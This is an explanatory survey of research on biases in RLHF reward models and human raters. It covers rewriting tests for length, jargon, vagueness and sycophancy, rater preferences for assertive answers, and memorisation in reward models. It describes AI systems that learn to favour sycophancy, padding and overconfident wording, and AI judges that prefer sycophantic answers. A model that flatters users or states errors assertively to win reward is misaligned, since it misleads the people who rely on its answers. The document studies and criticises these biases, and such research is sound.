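Length causes the most trouble, because nobody can make an answer longer without changing something else. The extra words can add facts, explain existing ones or repeat them, and a reward model could reasonably score each of these differently. *Compared to What?* (2026) calls such an intervention ill-defined, because "the effect of length" doesn't specify which longer answer to compare. The paper lists three remedies: describe the change more precisely, make it in several ways and check that the effect is stable, or establish when an average over the different ways is meaningful.

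GPT-4o also tends to pad text when it lengthens it and to condense text when it shortens it. The unintended changes therefore depend on whether the text is being lengthened or shortened, so the first assumption fails. In the example about stretching, the highest-scoring version was both shorter and better written than the padded one.

RATE's small effects for length are therefore best read as effects of GPT-4o's padding. They are consistent with a reward model that favours long answers mainly for their content. However, in *One Bias After Another* (2026), Fein, Lamparth and colleagues measured biases in five high-quality reward models and found that problems with length, sycophancy and overconfidence persist.

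More precise instructions help. *VoirDire* (2026), a study of AI judges, uses a concision prompt that allows the rewriter to remove only redundancy and filler and requires it to keep every fact, number, name and claim. *DynaCF* (2026) shortens a chosen answer only if it was substantially longer than the rejected one. It also adds automatic checks, discarding a rewrite that shares too few words with the original or, for some kinds of text, doesn't preserve the numbers. Such checks would have caught the missing songs, but probably not the change from "able" to "unable", which leaves nearly every word in place.

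Another safeguard is to measure how much the score changes when the rewriter rewords an answer without changing the feature. *Compared to What?* recommends this baseline and counts only the part of an effect that exceeds it. If such rewording typically shifts the score by 0.3 points in either direction, a shift of 0.3 after a change of tone is no evidence that tone matters.

### "Flattery, Fluff, and Fog"

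A rewriting test shows which features raise the reward, but whether that is a bias depends on the standard of comparison. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) used human choices as the standard for five features common in chatbot answers: sycophancy, padding, vagueness, jargon and list formatting (labeled "structure" in the paper).

The researchers gathered 100 questions for each feature. For length, structure and jargon, they took questions from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots. For sycophancy, GPT-4o generated questions that state an opinion, such as whether modern art is lazy. The questions for vagueness were about research on language processing, where a good answer has to be specific. GPT-4o answered each question, rewrote the answer to strengthen the feature, and then rewrote that version to weaken the feature. Following RATE, the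 researchers compared the two rewrites and left out the original answer.

Three people judged each pair. The researchers judged the pairs for vagueness themselves, because the questions required expertise, and recruited people through Prolific, a website for online studies, to judge the other features. They also tested three AI judges and four reward models built on Gemma 2 and Llama 3, with 2 billion to 27 billion parameters.

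Their two measures are easy to confuse. Skew is the share of pairs in which a model prefers the version with more of the feature. Miscalibration is the share of pairs in which the model's choice differs from the majority of the people. Suppose there are ten pairs, people prefer the jargon-heavy version in the first five, and a reward model prefers it in the last five. Both have a skew of 50%, but the model disagrees with people on every pair, so its miscalibration is 100%.

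| Feature | Reward models' skew | People's skew |
|---|---|---|
| Structure | 89.5% | About the same |
| Vagueness | About 61% | Far lower |
| Length | 60.1% | 33.7% |
| Jargon | 47.5% | 20.9% |
| Sycophancy | Slightly below people's | About 50% |

The reward models' strongest preference was for lists, but people shared it, so by this standard it is barely a bias. The bias toward jargon was larger. The reward models chose the jargon-heavy version slightly less than half the time, which would look neutral in an audit without human judges, but people chose it only about a fifth of the time.

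The reward models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs across the five features, and on more than 50% each for jargon and vagueness. If a reward model and the people chose independently, at the rates in the table, they would disagree on about 49% of the jargon pairs. The reward models' choices between plain and technical wording therefore contained essentially no information about which version people would prefer.

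A skew of 60% indicates only a mild preference for padded answers, which is consistent with the small average effect of length in RATE. It is still a clear bias, because people preferred the padded version in only a third of the pairs. Skew doesn't measure the size of a preference, though. A reward model that scored the longer answer 0.01 points higher in every pair would have a skew of 100%.

The AI judges' miscalibration was highest for length and vagueness. They also chose the sycophantic version roughly 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people, so an auditor who used one of them to decide whether a reward model is too sycophantic would be relying on a judge that itself favors sycophancy.

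The human standard is unreliable for some features. Bharadwaj and colleagues report an agreement rate that counts a unanimous vote as 1 and a two-to-one vote as ⅔, so it can't fall below 67%. For length it was 71.9%, so only about 16% of the votes were unanimous. Three people choosing at random would be unanimous 25% of the time. Even a very good reward model would often differ from a majority that could easily have gone the other way. Agreement was highest for vagueness, at 85.7%, or about 57% unanimous, but the researchers did that voting themselves and knew what they were testing.

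Some pairs also differed in more than the intended feature. In the paper's example for vagueness, the specific answer is continuous prose, while the vague one is divided under labels such as "Data Utilization" and "Diverse Applications". The instruction for vague rewrites asked GPT-4o to touch on many aspects of the topic, which encourages this kind of layout. Since the reward models strongly favour structure, some of their apparent preference for vagueness may be a preference for structure. Rewriting twice doesn't remove this difference, because only the vague version has the layout.

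### Tracing the biases to the training data

All four reward models had trained on the same public collection of preference pairs, from the developer Skywork. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 of these pairs. When only one answer in a pair had list formatting, the rater had chosen that answer 65.5% of the time. For jargon, the figure was 54.4%.

In the training pairs, jargon was slightly more common in the better answers, perhaps because the people or models who used technical terms also knew more. In the rewritten pairs, where the content was meant to stay the same, people mostly rejected the version with jargon. A reward model trained only on the first kind of pair has little chance to learn that people don't want the jargon itself.

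The researchers also correlated each feature difference with the choices in the rewritten pairs. The correlation averaged +0.36 for the reward models' choices and −0.12 for people's. They conclude that reward models amplify small imbalances in the training data. This is plausible, but an imbalance of 54.4% to 45.6% is slight, and the researchers didn't train a reward model on data without it. The preference for jargon could also come from the base models, as the preferences for "freedom" and "love" seem to.

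### Repairing a reward model with rewritten pairs

Counterfactual pairs can also serve as training data. Bharadwaj and colleagues looked for preference pairs in which neither answer had a given feature and had GPT-4o add it to the rejected answer. They then trained the reward models further on 500 to 1,000 of these altered pairs per feature, with the chosen answer still labeled as the better one. For structure and jargon, they mixed in 250 ordinary examples from Chatbot Arena to keep the training data from becoming too unusual.

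Average miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. The average gap between the reward models' skew and people's fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. The results varied by feature. The table gives changes in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Feature | Change in skew | Change in miscalibration |
|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 (−43.2 to −16.5) | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |
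| Jargon | −25.8 (−39.1 to −12.5) | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
| Length | −15.2 (−29.7 to −0.7) | −3.4 (−17.8 to 11.0) |
| Structure | −10.0 (−20.2 to 0.2) | +4.7 (−5.4 to 14.9) |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 (−22.8 to 6.9) | +3.8 (−11.0 to 18.7) |

Only vagueness and jargon improved clearly on both measures. For length, the reward models chose the padded version less often, but there is no firm evidence that they agreed with people more. For structure and sycophancy, the estimates show slightly worse agreement with people, but the intervals include zero. The reward models had not favoured either of these features more than people did, so there was no excess preference to remove.

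The training can overshoot because of how the researchers built the pairs. The chosen answer was already better than the rejected one before GPT-4o altered it, and the two differ in many other ways. The new pairs therefore add a correlation between jargon and losing to offset the original one between jargon and winning. They don't teach the reward model that an answer with jargon is worse than the same answer without it. Researchers have to find by trial and error how many of these pairs to add, and they should add none for a feature that people like as much as the reward model does.

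Training on length, jargon and vagueness together worked about as well. The reward models' skew for jargon fell from 47.5% to just over 23%, close to people's 20.9%. Their skew for length fell from 60.1% to 45.2%, still well above people's 33.7%. Average scores on RewardBench dropped by about 0.9%.

A nearly unchanged average can hide worse performance on particular kinds of prompt. Lamparth and colleagues describe research on two other corrections for length, one that balanced the training data and one that separated length from the rest of the reward. Both weakened the link between length and reward, but they also lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts for which people wanted the longer answer. *BiasReducer* (2026) proposes editing the part of the reward model that computes the score, and uses training on counterfactual pairs as a baseline.

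### What rewriting adds to a regression, and what it costs

The main advantage of a rewriting test is that the auditor doesn't have to measure every rival explanation. For example, to separate hedging from accuracy, the rewriter only has to change the hedging without changing the accuracy, which the auditor can check by reading a sample of the rewrites. Rewriting can also create combinations of features that the data lack, such as long hedged answers.

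Rewriting is cheap unless people check the results. Reber and colleagues paid roughly $60 for both rewrites of 25,000 film reviews, or about a quarter of a cent per review. Bharadwaj and colleagues paid $1 per human judgement. At that price, three judgements on each of 100 pairs would cost $300 per feature, or $5,700 for 19 features, the number in SEAL. Each feature would also need its own instructions and several rounds of reading and revising them. A regression can include all 19 features at once and use answers that have already been scored.

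Rewriting answers also can't show how much of the variation in reward the features account for together, which a regression can estimate. A feature may have a large effect when a rewriter adds it but almost never occur in real answers. It therefore makes sense to find candidates with a regression and test the strongest ones by rewriting. The automated search that found Skywork-V2-8B's preference for extra spaces also uses rewritten answers for its final test.

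Even a careful rewriting test measures the effect of an edit, which reflects the rewriter's idea of the feature. *LIBERTy* (2026) tested this with texts from a known causal process, so it could work out how each text would have read if one factor had been different. Explanations based on language models' rewrites did poorly when compared with these texts, although they had done well when compared with human rewrites. The paper's explanation is that people and language models both make the smallest edit that seems to fit, while a real change in the underlying factor alters the text in other ways too. A chatbot that learns to sound more confident may likewise leave out caveats, choose different examples and attempt questions it used to decline, so replacing "probably" with "definitely" in its old answers won't show how the reward model would score the new ones.

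## What do human raters reward, and what do reward models learn from them?

A reward model's preference may come from its raters' habits or from a pattern that appeared in the answers they chose but didn't influence their choices. To tell these cases apart, an auditor has to study the raters' choices and then check how models trained on those choices score new answers.

### Assertive answers and missed errors

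*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) describes an early experiment on how an answer's tone affects the people judging it. Five chatbots summarised news articles, described products and answered how-to questions, while hidden instructions controlled their style. One instruction called for assertive answers, as if the chatbot knew the topic very well, and another called for cautious, uncertain answers, as if the topic were unfamiliar. Two more called for simple or complex language, and a fifth set of answers had no style instruction.

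One group of crowdworkers marked errors in the answers. Separate groups rated overall quality, assertiveness and complexity. The instructions might have changed how many errors the answers actually contained, so the researchers also checked 300 answers for factual errors themselves. The table leaves out answers that refused the request.

| Version | Answers that raters marked as factually wrong | Answers that the researchers marked as factually wrong |
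|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No style instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The raters found the most errors in the cautious answers and the fewest in the assertive ones, while the researchers found the opposite. The share of assertive answers marked wrong was about eleven times as high for the researchers as for the raters, even though the raters were told to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google. Hosking and colleagues think the cautious answers contained fewer errors because they were shorter and made fewer claims.

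The researchers checked only 300 answers across five versions, so 24.6% is about 14 answers and 20.3% about 12. With a difference that small, the assertive answers may not really have been less accurate than the ones without a style instruction. The gap between 2.2% and 24.6% is too large to be chance, but it depends on the researchers' own judgement, which they acknowledge isn't strictly unbiased.

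Answers that people rated as more assertive also had higher quality ratings, with a correlation of 0.68. Hosking and colleagues couldn't tell whether assertive answers seem better or good answers seem more assertive. Their question may have strengthened the link, because it asked how "assertive and persuasive" each answer was, and people usually find good answers more persuasive. When the hidden instruction made answers more assertive, their quality ratings rose only slightly. The cautious answers had the lowest ratings, but the cautious instruction also raised the share of refusals from 3.5% to 24%, which may explain part of the drop.

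In another experiment, with 900 answers, the researchers used a regression to test how ten kinds of error affected quality ratings from a separate group of people. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the ratings most, and factual errors had a much smaller effect. Refusals are easier to spot than factual errors, which take time to find. The regression may understate the effect of factual errors, because crowdworkers had also supplied the error labels. If they missed most of the errors, many answers labelled accurate also contained errors, so they differed less from the answers labelled inaccurate than the labels implied.

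*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) warns that raters under time pressure may judge answers by superficial features. It also recommends letting raters answer "unsure", since a forced choice can record a preference they don't have.

People other than paid raters also trust confident answers too much, and *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) reports this in several languages. But people can make good use of hedging when it is accurate. In an experiment described in *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026), an AI partner hedged all the turns where it was wrong and no others. People then accepted 34% of the wrong turns, compared with 59% without the hedges, and their acceptance of correct turns hardly changed. When the hedges followed the AI's own uncertainty instead, 13 of the 42 hedged turns were correct, and the hedging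 had no statistically significant effect. The experiment measured what people accepted during a shared task, so it doesn't show which of two answers a rater would choose. It does show that accurate hedges can help people reject wrong answers, a benefit that could be lost if a reward model penalised all hedges alike.

### Measurable and expressed preferences

Hosking and colleagues chose in advance to study assertiveness and complexity. *What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that finds features without researchers having to specify them first. It needs only preference data, not a reward model.

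They distinguish measurable preferences from expressed ones. A preference is measurable if the two answers in a pair regularly differ in the relevant way, such as one using emoji and the other not. It is expressed if that difference also predicts which answer raters choose. If the two answers in every pair share the same view, whether secular or traditional, raters' choices can't reveal which view they prefer, even if they care deeply, and a reward model can't learn that preference from those choices.

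To find the measurable preferences, Movva and colleagues turned each answer into an embedding of 1,536 numbers and subtracted one answer's embedding from the other's. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 32 features on these differences. On average, about four features were active per pair. A positive value meant the first answer had more of the feature, and a negative value meant the second did.

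To name each feature, GPT-5 then read five pairs in which the feature had a high value and described what distinguished the answers, for example "uses emojis". It did this five times with different samples of pairs. A smaller model, GPT-5 mini, applied each description to 300 other pairs and judged which answer fitted it better. The researchers kept the description whose judgements correlated best with the feature's values, and dropped the feature if that correlation wasn't statistically significant.

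Finally, the researchers used logistic regression to predict the raters' choices from each feature, controlling for the difference in word count. They converted the coefficients into percentage-point changes in an answer's predicted chance of winning.

The method uses the raters' choices only in the final step, so a developer can run the earlier steps before paying for any ratings. Movva and colleagues show why this is useful by comparing PRISM with Community Alignment, another public dataset. Raters for both datasets got the same instruction to start conversations about values. PRISM's answers came from 21 chatbots and differ mainly in style, tone and whether the chatbot engages with the question at all. Community Alignment's answers came from one chatbot, which was prompted for four answers with diverse values, and they differ more in content, such as whether they recommend luxury or budget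 options. A reward model would therefore learn different things from the two datasets even if their raters had identical tastes.

The features' names are only approximate. Across seven datasets, the average correlation between a feature's values and GPT-5 mini's judgements was 0.33. With 300 pairs, a correlation of about 0.18 passes the significance test. Even a perfect name would give a correlation below 1, because GPT-5 mini could only answer "first", "second" or "neither", but many features evidently respond to more than their names describe. Movva and colleagues treat the names as starting points and advise reading the underlying answers.

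It is also unclear how reproducible the features are. Movva and colleagues repeated their analysis of HH-RLHF with a different embedding model and with a different random starting point, and found similar features each time. Verhoeven and colleagues tried the method on PRISM and Community Alignment and had difficulty reproducing the published features. Many of the features they found had nearly identical names, whichever embedding model or settings they used.

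### How raters treat certainty

The effect of expressing certainty varies greatly between datasets. The table shows how much an answer's predicted chance of winning changes when it has the feature, at equal length. In the Reddit data, people wrote the answers, and upvotes replace raters' choices.

| Dataset | Feature | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit | Gives a definitive answer | +8 |
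| Community Alignment | Says the answer depends on the person's preferences and circumstances | +1 |
| PRISM | Asserts definitive opinions | −8 |
| PRISM | Expresses uncertainty instead of answering | −10 |
| PRISM | Won't express opinions on controversial topics | −14 |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects instead of answering directly | −14 |
| Chatbot Arena | Uses cautious, noncommittal framing | −21 |

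In PRISM, raters marked answers down both for definitive opinions and for uncertainty. PRISM encouraged people to discuss contentious subjects such as abortion and religion. On those subjects, raters wanted the chatbot to engage with the question and give several viewpoints without taking a side, so neither a refusal nor a firm opinion satisfied them.

The feature in HH-RLHF combines uncertainty with deflection. "I'm not sure what you mean" would have the feature. "This will probably help, but check with a doctor" also expresses uncertainty, but it may not have the feature because it answers the user. The 14-point penalty may therefore mostly reflect unhelpful answers rather than hedging. An auditor who counted hedging words would not distinguish between the two sentences.

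The table is also weak evidence about confidence in factual claims. Movva and colleagues removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as maths and coding problems, partly because embeddings are unlikely to capture whether an answer is right. Hosking and colleagues' experiment is better evidence about confidence because it compared the raters' judgements of accuracy with a separate check.

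Each dataset had its own autoencoder, so features with similar names may not be the same. For a fairer comparison, Movva and colleagues had GPT-5 mini apply one set of descriptions to 10,000 pairs from each of five datasets. The differences remained, and some effects changed direction between datasets. Flippant jokes raised an answer's chance of winning on Reddit and Chatbot Arena and lowered it in HH-RLHF. Chatbot Arena's users strongly preferred an informal tone, which drew the largest penalty in PRISM. Developers often train a reward model on a mix of datasets, in which these preferences can cancel out or combine unpredictably.

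Preferences for direct, relevant answers and structured formatting were more consistent across the datasets. In Community Alignment, an answer written as narrative prose instead of a list was 48 points less likely to win. But individual raters differed most on this feature, and Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% of them preferred paragraphs. A standard reward model gives each answer one score for everyone, so it can only learn the majority's preference for lists.

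### How much do the named features explain?

Movva and colleagues predicted the rater's choice from all of a pair's feature values together. For comparison, they trained a 3-billion-parameter reward model on the same data. The features reached an average AUC of 0.672 and the reward model reached 0.766; guessing gives 0.5. In the last column, 100% would mean that the features improve on guessing by as much as the reward model does.

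| Dataset | AUC of the features | AUC of the reward model | Share of the reward model's improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 0.700 | 0.716 | 93% |
| PRISM | 0.671 | 0.722 | 77% |
| Community Alignment | 0.687 | 0.769 | 70% |
| Reddit | 0.717 | 0.833 | 65% |
| HH-RLHF | 0.587 | 0.789 | 30% |

The average share is 67%, which is impressive for about four active features per pair. But the reward model may not use those features. Two methods can predict the same choices using different information, and Movva and colleagues describe their features as correlates of the raters' choices, not causes.

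The features do worst on HH-RLHF, the source of the 14-point penalty for uncertainty. That penalty is a real pattern in the data, but most of what a reward model can learn from HH-RLHF comes from other patterns. The autoencoder only partly explains the features' poor result, since the full embeddings reached just 0.647. Those embeddings covered only the answers, and adding information about how each answer relates to its prompt raised the figure to 0.674. The rest of the gap may come from details that a general-purpose embedding leaves out.

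Some of the people who rated answers for Community Alignment explained their choices in writing, which provides another check on the features. One rater chose a bike-tour itinerary because its list format made the route easier to follow, and the feature for lists was active in that pair. An AI judge compared 5,000 explanations with the active features and found at least one match in 60.4% of cases. The rate was 33.3% when the judge used four randomly chosen inactive features instead.

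The improvement over random features is substantial, but the AI judge counted a match whenever the topic agreed, even if the direction was opposite. If a rater said they liked a response's discussion of AI, that explanation would match the feature "does not discuss AI". The test shows that the method often finds a topic the rater considered relevant, but not that it identifies what the rater liked about it. People are also poor at explaining their own choices, so agreement with their explanations doesn't prove that a feature influenced those choices.

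Three outside machine-learning researchers reviewed 47 features that predicted choices. By majority, they rated all 47 clear and 41 helpful for understanding the raters. Movva and colleagues also compared their method with Inverse Constitutional AI, which asks a language model to read preference pairs and propose principles that explain them. Each method supplied ten features for each of five datasets. Of the 50 features from each method, 43 of Movva and colleagues' significantly predicted choices, compared with 28 from Inverse Constitutional AI. Inverse Constitutional AI tended to find broad principles, such as answering the question directly, and missed the penalty for refusals in Chatbot Arena.

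Another approach starts from the reasons people give for their choices. *From Weights to Words* (2026) collects feedback in ordinary language and uses a language model to condense the stated reasons into a few named dimensions. This can reveal concerns that an automated search misses, but it depends on people knowing why they chose as they did.

### How a choice can teach the wrong lesson

Raters' choices can mislead a reward model even when they are sensible. In Community Alignment, answers that emphasised environmental sustainability were 34 points less likely to win. The pairs suggest that raters were rejecting sustainability advice the user hadn't asked for. When one user asked for stylish outfits for a formal event, the rejected answer recommended renting or thrift shopping for the sake of the planet. Another user wanted help building a website and received advice about choosing a host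 that runs on renewable energy. Hostility to environmentalism is an unlikely explanation, because 75% of the raters placed themselves in the political centre or on the left.

The raters probably rejected these answers because the advice was irrelevant. But a reward model trained on such pairs could learn to penalise any mention of sustainability, even in an answer about reducing a household's emissions. Movva and colleagues see a similar risk in HH-RLHF, where a model might learn to avoid expressing any uncertainty when the raters only wanted an answer. They didn't test whether reward models make either mistake.

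The researchers tested how the labels affect a reward model's treatment of unsafe requests. In Chatbot Arena, refusing the user's request lowered an answer's chance of winning by 31 percentage points, the largest effect in that dataset. In the pairs where the refusal feature was strongest, one answer was typically a justified refusal and the other contained sexual, toxic or otherwise harmful content. People almost always chose the harmful answer.

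Movva and colleagues trained a reward model on these choices and tested it on the safety questions in RewardBench 2, where it scored 8.9%, compared with 25% for guessing. They then swapped the chosen and rejected answers in the 1,000 pairs where the feature was strongest and retrained the model. Its accuracy rose to 46.2%, with no clear loss on the benchmark's other questions. Because the two training sets differed only in the swapped labels, this is much stronger evidence that the reward model had learned the raters' preference than a regression coefficient would be.

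The first reward model had learned its raters' preference accurately. It failed by the benchmark's standard of safety, which many Chatbot Arena voters didn't share.

### Errors that more raters won't fix

Raters make both random and systematic mistakes. Random mistakes, such as accidentally clicking the wrong answer, largely cancel out in a large dataset. But when many raters share a tendency, such as trusting assertive answers, adding similar raters only measures that tendency more precisely.

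Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that stress could be one source of such a shared tendency, because raters under sustained strain may come to prefer answers that offer immediate emotional acknowledgement and unconditional validation. Suppose 20% of the choices come from strained raters, and strain makes them 15 percentage points more likely to choose a validating answer. The overall chance of choosing that answer then rises by 3 points, for example from 50% to 53%, however large the dataset is.

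A reward model that fits this shift exactly will raise the validating answer's score by 0.12 points relative to the other answer. If a chatbot is then trained to the ideal solution with β = 0.1, this increase multiplies the validating answer's probability relative to the other answer's by 3.3. The same arithmetic applies to any shared tendency, whether or not stress causes it.

This is an untested hypothesis, and Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk present no data of their own. The figures in the example are illustrative. Most public evidence of psychological strain comes from content moderators, who have to look at violent and abusive material, and little of it concerns people who compare chatbot answers. The two jobs may share employers and sometimes workers, but nobody has shown that strain from one carries over to the other.

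The hypothesis predicts that raters' preference for validating answers grows with the amount of distressing material they have seen, and that the effect is strongest for prompts about crisis, loneliness or loss. Testing this would require companies' records of who rated which answers and when. The hypothesis would lose support if raters' choices stayed stable after accounting for changes in topic, chatbot version and instructions. If the choices shifted, text features such as emotional words could show the change but couldn't identify stress as the cause.

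### What reward models learn as rules and what they memorise

Verhoeven and colleagues studied what reward models learn from raters' choices by comparing models that had seen a given pair during training with models that hadn't. They trained the same 1-billion-parameter Llama model separately on 25 subsets of PRISM, and did the same for Community Alignment. Each pair was in 20 of the 25 subsets. Each subset included either all of a rater's pairs or none of them, so a model couldn't learn a person's taste from some pairs and apply it to the others.

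For each pair, they calculated the average probability the models gave the rater's choice. Suppose it is 95% for models trained on the pair and 30% for the others. The models' general rules then predict the wrong choice, and only training on that pair corrects them. The difference of 65 percentage points measures how much the models memorised the pair. If the figures are 95% and 90%, the models could have predicted the choice almost as well from other pairs.

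Verhoeven and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict these probabilities from their 84 text features and from information about the raters, the conversations and the chatbots. The text features cover length and complexity, emotion, politeness, conversational moves such as apologies, signs of sycophancy, and behaviours such as complying or refusing. SHAP values showed how much each input contributed to the network's predictions.

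Length and complexity contributed more than twice as much to the predictions for unseen PRISM pairs as for seen ones. The reward models usually predicted a rater's choice of the longer or more complex answer without having seen the pair, but tended to predict a choice of the shorter or simpler one only after training on it. Similarly, they readily predicted choices of compliant answers but had to memorise cases in which a rater preferred a refusal.

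Verhoeven and colleagues also trained a sparse autoencoder to describe different groups of pairs in PRISM. The pairs that models predicted well whether or not they had seen them tended to contain long, neutral answers that complied with the request. In the pairs that needed the most memorisation, the chosen answer was often very short, sometimes a single word.

These rules match what raters in PRISM preferred. Movva and colleagues found that an informative answer of several sentences was 44 points more likely to win there than a refusal or a brief acknowledgement, while answering only "yes" made a response 32 points less likely to win. The reward models seem to have learned a real human preference but applied it where it didn't fit.

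Verhoeven and colleagues call this overgeneralisation, but failing on the exceptions doesn't prove that a model relies on length too much. If raters choose the longer answer 60% of the time, a model with no other information does best by always choosing the longer answer, and it will still be wrong 40% of the time. A model relies on length too much if it gives length more weight than the raters do when everything else is equal. Counterfactual pairs test that more directly, and in Bharadwaj and colleagues' experiment reward models did favour padded answers more often than people did.

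Sycophancy contributed little in either dataset. The models did worse on unseen pairs when only the chosen answer accepted the user's framing without question. They apparently hadn't learned to reward that kind of sycophancy as a general rule, although people sometimes chose it.

### The influence of the chatbot, the rater and the dataset

In PRISM, the strongest factor was which chatbots had written the two answers. The reward models weren't given the chatbots' names, so they must have relied on something in the text. They consistently scored some chatbots higher than others, and their ranking of the 21 chatbots largely matched the raters'. On unseen pairs, they did much worse when a rater had preferred an answer from a chatbot that usually lost.

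This could be a shortcut, in which the reward model identifies the chatbot from its phrasing and scores the answer by how well that chatbot usually does. But better chatbots tend to write better answers, so a chatbot's identity is partly a proxy for quality that the 84 text features don't capture. The SHAP values can't separate the two explanations. The difference matters because a reward model that relies on style could undervalue a good answer from a new chatbot that writes differently. Verhoeven and colleagues recommend testing reward models on chatbots left out of the training data.

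In Community Alignment, where all the answers came from one chatbot, the reward models did much worse on unseen pairs from people with at most a secondary education, who made up about 14% of the raters. Verhoeven and colleagues found that these raters didn't differ from the others in their English or in the topics they discussed. Nearly all of the less educated raters had joined in a second wave of recruitment, which aimed to include more people like them. The researchers therefore attribute the result to how the dataset was collected, though the two groups may have wanted different things from a chatbot.

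The strength of a rater's preference also mattered, but mostly for pairs the models had trained on. In PRISM, people scored answers from 1 to 100, and the models became most confident about pairs with a wide gap in scores. Verhoeven and colleagues argue that reward models waste capacity by memorising easy cases instead of difficult ones. The training method may partly explain the PRISM result, because it included a term based on the score gap.

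Community Alignment's raters only picked their favourite answer, so the researchers estimated how strong each preference was from how often people who saw the same prompt agreed. When people disagree about the same prompt, a standard reward model cannot perform well, even if it uses its capacity perfectly.

The experiment also encouraged memorisation, because Verhoeven and colleagues trained the models for three passes through the data to study it. Accuracy on new pairs was highest after one pass, at 65% on PRISM and 72% on Community Alignment, and fell to 63% and 69% after three. A smaller set of runs on PRISM with a 3-billion-parameter model gave similar results, but even that model is much smaller than leading reward models.

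### What the R² values measure

The neural network's R² values describe how well it predicted the reward models' success at matching the raters' choices:

| Dataset | Pairs the reward models had trained on | Unseen pairs |
|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| Community Alignment | 0.63 | 0.38 |

They don't show how much of the variation in reward scores the text features explain. For each pair, the network predicted the probability that the reward models gave to the answer the rater chose. This probability depends on the gap between the two scores, but it is high only when the reward models agree with the rater. Some of the network's inputs help predict agreement without indicating which answer will score higher. For example, a reward model is more likely to agree with a rater who has a strong preference, but this doesn't help predict the scores unless we know which answer the rater chose.

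The SHAP values also depend on all the inputs, including the chatbots' identities and information about raters. Verhoeven and colleagues report how well each group of inputs predicts on its own, but the results are hard to interpret. For unseen PRISM pairs, the strength of the rater's preference had an R² of 0.30. Length and complexity had an R² of 0.00, even though their SHAP values were the second largest of any group. It would therefore be wrong to conclude that readable text features account for half of what these reward models do.

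To measure that share, an auditor would have to put the two answers in each pair in random order and predict the gap between their reward scores from the text features alone.

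## Which known biases do text features catch, and which do they miss?

Auditors can test text features on biases that researchers have already documented by asking whether a simple count, a word list or a trained classifier would have revealed each one. Lamparth and colleagues list such biases in current reward models, including overconfidence, sycophancy, redundant spaces and invented details.

### Length and formatting

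The classic bias is towards length, which Singhal and other researchers described in 2023. According to Lamparth and colleagues' summary of that work, longer answers are more common among those raters choose. A reward model can therefore learn to treat length as a sign of quality. Any count of words, tokens or characters would reveal this preference.

Current reward models can also prefer shorter answers. Fein and colleagues tested five models on grade-school maths problems, each with a concise correct answer, a padded version of that answer and an incorrect answer. The concise answers averaged 171 words, the incorrect ones 184 and the padded ones 477. A reward model without a length bias should prefer the correct answer to the incorrect one equally often, whether or not the correct answer is padded.

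All five models failed this test. The oldest, the OpenAssistant model that SEAL had examined, did no better than chance at choosing the correct answer when it was concise, but did well when it was padded. Several newer models chose the correct answer less often when it was padded. Their developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for long answers. Fein and colleagues conclude that such efforts can create the opposite bias.

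The direction of the length preference may also depend on the question. Two Skywork reward models preferred longer answers when Ghate and colleagues used questions about personal values, although three of Fein and colleagues' five models also came from Skywork. A word count can detect a preference in either direction, but an auditor who pools maths problems with questions about values might find an average preference close to zero.

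A length bias can also arise without human choices. Lamparth and colleagues cite research in which the reward came from a written checklist. Criteria that required something to be present carried 90.2% of the weight, and longer answers to the same prompt tended to meet more of them. Length showed no such link with criteria that required something to be absent.

Formatting is nearly as easy to count. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) measures a bias toward paragraphs by counting paragraph breaks. Wang and colleagues had language models add seven kinds of formatting to answers and scored the results with Skywork-V2-8B. Across 512 varied prompts, only bold type raised the score, so the preference for lists in how-to guides did not show up. Counting symbols would reveal both preferences if the auditor analysed the how-to guides separately.

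### Hedging and confidence

Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, reported that reward models penalize hedging. They used the same OpenAssistant model to score 30 common ways of starting an answer to questions about capital cities. Plain openings averaged 4.03 points, emphatic ones such as "I'm 100% certain" averaged 0.82, and hedged ones such as "I think it's" averaged −1.86. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the gap between plain and hedged openings corresponds to a 99.7% chance that the plain one is preferred. However, the model scored only openings, not complete answers, so the gap could be smaller in ordinary text.

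A list of hedges would reveal this penalty, but a single certainty score that added emphatic words and subtracted hedges would describe it badly, because the plain openings beat the emphatic ones by more than three points. Such a score would also misjudge how confident plain statements sound to people. Zhou and colleagues showed 25 participants the beginnings of answers and asked whether they would rely on the answer or look it up. Participants relied on plain and emphatic answers nearly 90% of the time and chose to look up about 90% of the hedged ones. People apparently hear a plain statement as confident, even though it contains no certainty words for the score to count.

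The researchers then looked for the same preference in the reward model's training data. They compiled 105 hedging expressions and 76 emphatic ones from chatbots' answers, and revised their search patterns six times until the patterns were over 90% accurate. Hedges appeared in 5.02% of rejected answers and 4.47% of chosen ones. Emphatic expressions were also slightly more common in rejected answers, at 2.95% compared with 2.72%. The raters had a mild preference against hedging but none for emphasis. The reward model's penalty looks much larger, but it was measured on different texts, so these figures can't show how much the model amplified the raters' preference.

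Fein and colleagues retested the penalty on their five reward models, using complete answers to questions on maths, common sense and general knowledge. One version stated the answer directly, and the other began "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". They argue that a model that knows the subject should rank the answers in this order:

1. correct and direct
2. correct and hedged
3. incorrect and hedged
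4. incorrect and direct

All five models significantly preferred direct incorrect answers to hedged incorrect ones, which reverses the last two places. Hedging the correct answer also lowered the models' accuracy by 22.6% on average. The penalty for hedging is therefore not limited to one old model, though this test used only one hedging phrase.

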